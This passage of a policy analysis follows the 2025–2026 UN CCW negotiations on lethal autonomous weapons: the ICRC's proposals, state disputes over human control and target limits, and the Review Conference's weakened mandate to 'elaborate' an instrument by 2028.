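| 12 May 2025 | Box III, paragraph 6D(iv) | Military objectives by nature, as the ICRC later cited it |
| 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 7E | "Military objects", within a defined perimeter |
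| July 2026 draft report | None | Removed |
| ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Paragraph 36(b) bis | Military objectives by nature |

Ireland had asked in March for a firmer clause, without the words that made it only an example. Sweden wanted to delete the clause and two other items on the list because the same paragraph already mentioned limits on types of targets.

The December wording was looser than the ICRC wanted, although the ICRC later cited it as a version of the same restriction. "Military objects" could be limited to things like tanks, or it could cover anything that counts as a military objective at the time, including the bus. On the broader reading, the paragraph would repeat a rule that applies to every weapon.

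To restore the limit, the ICRC proposed adding "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature" to the draft report's list of measures for human control. The limit also mattered to the ICRC's other request, because a rule that allows attacks only on certain objects rules out weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots had welcomed the March clause as an attempt to deal with such weapons, while asking for an explicit ban. With the clause removed, the draft report contained neither the limit nor an explicit ban.

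### Human judgement and control

The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" appeared in both Box II and Box III in March. Varella reports that most delegations wanted to keep it or something similar, while others wanted to delete it. Many of its supporters saw it as a compromise. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ireland, Norway and the Philippines preferred "meaningful human control", an older phrase that campaigners also favour. Austria used "meaningful" to rule out nominal human input, such as an operator who approves whatever the machine suggests. Canada, France, Germany and Sweden were among those that accepted the chair's wording.

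In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan made the fullest case for requiring human control. It argued that IHL does not mention human control because, until now, people always made the critical decisions and there was no need to mention it. It added that "judgement without control is meaningless", since a commander who cannot intervene or override a weapon cannot act on a judgement. Norway also thought that users need control to act on their judgements.

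The United States answered that almost every delegation's armed forces already have weapons that identify, select and engage targets autonomously, which suggests that human control is not always necessary. It also complained that each delegation explained the phrase differently. Austria and Brazil proposed to give the phrase meaning through the measures in Box III and perhaps a technical annex. The United States asked why states would need the phrase if they could agree on the measures. Earlier that morning, Norway had responded to a similar suggestion from the day before by arguing that the phrase gives the work direction and shows what is special about autonomous weapons.

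Britain suggested that states avoid labels and say plainly what they meant. Israel proposed "appropriate human involvement", which would be required only where IHL obligations called for it. South Africa wanted to use "control" for handling the weapon and "judgement" for the higher-level decision on when and how to use it.

Much of this argument depended on what people are supposed to control. The United States was right that many existing weapons would fail a requirement for people to approve each target, but the ICRC does not require this. In its view, IHL depends on "context-specific human judgement", which users exercise before activation, and limits on targets, time and area make that judgement possible. On 12 May, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told states in New York that the joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General was a call "to preserve human control over the use of force" (Spoljaric,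 2025, *Preserving human control over the use of force*).

Human Rights Watch was stricter about timing. Asked by the chair whether indirect control could be enough, it said in May that people should exercise control at the time of attack rather than long before. Limits set in advance may be out of date by the time the weapon fires, and an off switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. The ICRC shares this worry, which is why it also wants supervision and the ability to switch weapons off.

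Western states divided between two working papers in 2025. Reaching Critical Will lists working paper 4, on the "human element", from Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and South Korea submitted working paper 7, which contains draft articles with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States had submitted a paper with the same title, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, in 2023.

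Each paper had eleven sponsors, and no state sponsored both. The European paper was about the human role, and its sponsors that spoke on 4 March all supported or accepted the chair's phrase. The sponsors of the draft articles were less united. Canada was comfortable with the phrase. Australia called it a pragmatic compromise but pointed out that it is not an existing rule of IHL.

The ICRC partly agrees with both groups. Like the sponsors of the draft articles, it derives many of its limits from existing IHL. But it also wants rules that go beyond that law, and a text based only on existing IHL might not include a ban on anti-personnel weapons.

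Delegates were still debating the meaning of the phrase in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The December text kept the phrase but reversed its nouns, and added a list of measures, much as Austria and Brazil had suggested. These include having a human assess the legal obligations and ensuring that the weapon does not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Under the text, states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than an obligation.

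The July 2026 draft report had a similar list in paragraph 36, and the ICRC urged states to keep its "current level of detail". After the Group adopted the final version in September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

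## When a draft is ready for treaty negotiations

The ICRC argued that the rolling text was good enough to negotiate from, and that states could settle their remaining disputes during the negotiations. On 3 March 2025, the first day of the talks, it told the Group that the text was "a good basis for negotiation" of a legal instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. It urged the parties to complete the elements that year, so that they could be the basis for negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026. It also asked delegations not to keep deleting text, since they were only compiling elements.

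Sierra Leone agreed that the elements "need not be perfect" to serve as a basis for negotiations, but warned that what the Group kept would shape the starting point for a treaty. The warning makes the first point harder to accept, because a weak starting text may be difficult to improve later.

### How the date moved

ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated the request in New York on 12 May 2025. She said the text was "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations", slightly more cautious wording than the ICRC had used in March. She gave no deadline but warned that the time left to regulate the weapons before they came into widespread use was "rapidly shrinking". She asked diplomats to think about how to start negotiations in the United Nations, in the CCW "and in other settings".

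No statement by the ICRC at the close of the September session appears to be public. Its next recorded request is in a working paper it submitted, instead of a general debate statement, for the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties in November 2025. In the paper, the ICRC (2025) urged states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument "as soon as possible in 2026".

The calendar made this difficult. The paper is dated 25 November 2025, 11 days after the annual meeting ended without opening negotiations. The parties' next scheduled chance to decide was the Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025). Unless they called a special meeting, negotiations could begin in 2026 only in the last six weeks of the year.

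By August 2026, the ICRC was asking the Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate in 2027.

| Date | What the ICRC asked states to do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Finish the elements in 2025 and use them to negotiate | A binding instrument by 2026 |
| May 2025 | Start negotiations, in the CCW or elsewhere | No date, but "I don't think we have more time to lose" |
| November 2025 | Start negotiations on a binding instrument | As soon as possible in 2026 |
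| August 2026 | Agree on a mandate at the Review Conference | Negotiations in 2027 |

The ICRC demanded a legally binding instrument throughout. Its target date moved because it could not set the CCW's timetable, and each new date was roughly the earliest the timetable still allowed. The change was still large. The joint appeal of October 2023 had called for a finished treaty by 2026, but less than three years later the ICRC was asking for talks in 2027.

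Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, a week before the Group's last session. They said the Review Conference offered "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate. "This year must mark a turning point", they added, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They also pointed out that scientists and engineers who develop these systems were calling for limits.

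### The joint statement of September 2025

The ICRC's best evidence that the text was ready came from states. At the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a statement for 39 High Contracting Parties, including itself. The observer states Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand associated themselves with it. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls the rolling text a work in progress but also a "sufficient basis" for negotiating an instrument. The 39 were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW and thought states could deal with any outstanding issues during those negotiations.

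The statement did not commit the states that joined it to a treaty. It refers only to "an instrument", never to a legally binding one, and it sets no date. France and Germany both joined the statement, but Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Politico's coverage, reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that at the Review Conference a year later France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

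In its November paper, the ICRC endorsed the statement, saying it shared the 39 parties' assessment of the text. In the next sentence, it urged states to start "such negotiations on a legally binding instrument". The ICRC itself added the words "legally binding", and a quick reader could think that all 39 had asked for a treaty.

The 39 countries that joined the statement were less than a third of the 128 parties. They included ten of the eleven sponsors of the European working paper on the human element, and the eleventh was the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks. None of the eleven sponsors of the American-backed draft articles joined, nor did Russia, China, India, Israel or Turkey. A large group therefore considered the text ready, but it included few of the states whose agreement was most in doubt.

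### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC's case for a treaty assumes that existing law has gaps. Russia rejected this at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026, saying that IHL fully applies to weapons using artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

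The United States was less categorical. It wanted the Group to explain in more detail how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their obligations. India also wanted the Group to keep deliberating, and warned against stigmatizing new technologies.

Austria answered that, without common rules, states would end up with "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The Geneva talks support this, since delegations that all accepted IHL still disagreed about what it requires of the people who use autonomous weapons. Russia's approach would leave those disagreements in place.

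But this mainly supports clarifying the law, which states could do in non-binding guidelines. A treaty would make the result harder for them to ignore later. A treaty is more clearly necessary for the ICRC's other goal, which was to add prohibitions that IHL does not contain.

Russia could have let others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. India's remark about stigma suggests that a state might still object because a treaty can affect how buyers, allies and the public see a weapon, even in countries that have not joined it.

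### A sufficient text with a missing ban

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called the set of elements in the July draft report "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, although it thought they lacked much of what would make a treaty worth having. It said that the absence of a ban on targeting people and the removal of the provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the elements. The ICRC wanted both provisions included so that the text would not "merely restate the provisions of IHL".

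These claims are consistent if "sufficient" means sufficient to start negotiations rather than to conclude them. The ICRC said that any future binding instrument would need the additional provisions. Diplomats can open negotiations with an incomplete draft, as the 39 states had also argued.

Negotiations in the CCW would also work by consensus, so a state that had kept the ban out of a draft with no legal force could also keep it out of a treaty, and would have even more reason to. The ICRC also asked states to preserve the text as a baseline while adding to it, but an opponent could reply that if the text is sufficient, it needs no additions.

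Waiting for a better draft was probably a worse option. The limit on targets had loosened by December 2025 and was gone by July 2026. More drafting in the Group was moving the text away from what the ICRC wanted. If the ICRC had withheld its support until the text included the ban, it would have had no draft to recommend to the Review Conference.

The text had other gaps. The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS still opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Even after the Group agreed on its final report, the United States said the Group needed more time to work out how IHL applies and when states should review modified weapons. France listed similar issues, including testing, limits on how far a system may change its own mission, and how to make accountability work in practice.

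France was nevertheless willing to accept a mandate to negotiate. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate "will not solve any outstanding issues". States that agreed on what the text lacked could still disagree about whether it was ready, because their decision depended less on the quality of the draft than on whether they wanted a treaty at all.

### The cost of waiting

The ICRC argues that states will find these weapons harder to regulate once they are widely used. By then, armies will have bought them, trained with them and planned around them. In November 2025, the ICRC cited their "increasing use" on the battlefield as a reason for urgency. A year later, activists said drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few places but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If so,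 states still had time to act, though perhaps not much. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, Stanciuc reports.

India drew a different lesson from the speed of change, saying that rules must be able to keep pace with evolving technology. This is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards too early, but a weaker objection to the ICRC's proposed ban, which depends on whether a weapon targets people, not on what software it uses.

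Anti-personnel mines show that states can ban a weapon after armies have used it for decades. Missing the early opportunity would therefore make a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons harder but not impossible. Until states agreed on a ban, the weapons would injure or kill people.

Delay also seems less necessary if states can write a treaty quickly. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Docherty worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but states negotiated both outside the CCW, so they are a poor guide to how long a treaty would take under its consensus rule.

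### The Group's final report

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. When in den Bosch presented it to the preparatory meeting the following week, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said that each delegation had felt it was making difficult concessions.

The report recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements, without prejudging the nature of the instrument or the result of future discussions. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the Group might continue its work. The ICRC had wanted states to use the report to start treaty negotiations, but the report did not recommend starting them.

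Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It said a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and the Group had deleted important paragraphs. Switzerland regretted losing elements it considered central, and Panama said the report had "very important gaps". All three, like the ICRC, still wanted negotiations to follow.

The United Nations transcript shows that the parties disagreed widely on the next step. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, while Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussions.

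The United States expected the work to need a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Panama proposed cutting the Group's meetings to at most five days if it was only going to repeat its old discussions. Panama also suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which sets out how parties can propose new protocols.

### The Review Conference

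Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. Stanciuc, citing NPR, reports that the ICRC also asked for binding rules within a year. Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported the call. According to Løvold, about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, while a clear majority at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

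On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

On Wednesday, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to keep "meaningful human control". Campaigners prefer this phrase to the rolling text's "context-appropriate" wording.

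Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters in the middle of the conference. If all 98 were High Contracting Parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. The count is not directly comparable with the 39 states of September 2025, because those 39 had said that a particular text was ready and had not specified a binding instrument.

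In most votes, that much support would have been enough. Under consensus, the supporters had to keep changing their proposal to win over the states that objected. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the wording changed:

- By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
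- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. That night it became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said whether any of the instrument would be binding.
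- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. The parties would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under IHL, and a group of government experts would report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. No official final document from the conference appears to be public yet, so the wording comes from journalists and campaigners, whose accounts agree on the main phrase and the 2028 date.

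The accounts differ more about who was responsible. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and he writes that both had been chipping away at the text. But according to Bot Mutiny, diplomats speaking to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately filibustering and said the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules.

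These accounts are compatible. The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules and wanted a much longer process, but Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" even after the supporters had given up on a guaranteed treaty. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The decisive meeting was closed, and these reports don't show whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

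The new mandate goes further than the old one in one respect. The Group had been working on elements of an instrument, and the parties have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

But the parties had already used the word "elaborate" in the Group's mandate for 2023. The instrument could still be a political declaration, and one objection in 2028 could stop the parties from adopting it as a protocol.

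The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the issue to the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026) argued in *No weapon, technology or method of war* that people must stay in control of the fighting, whatever weapons armies use.
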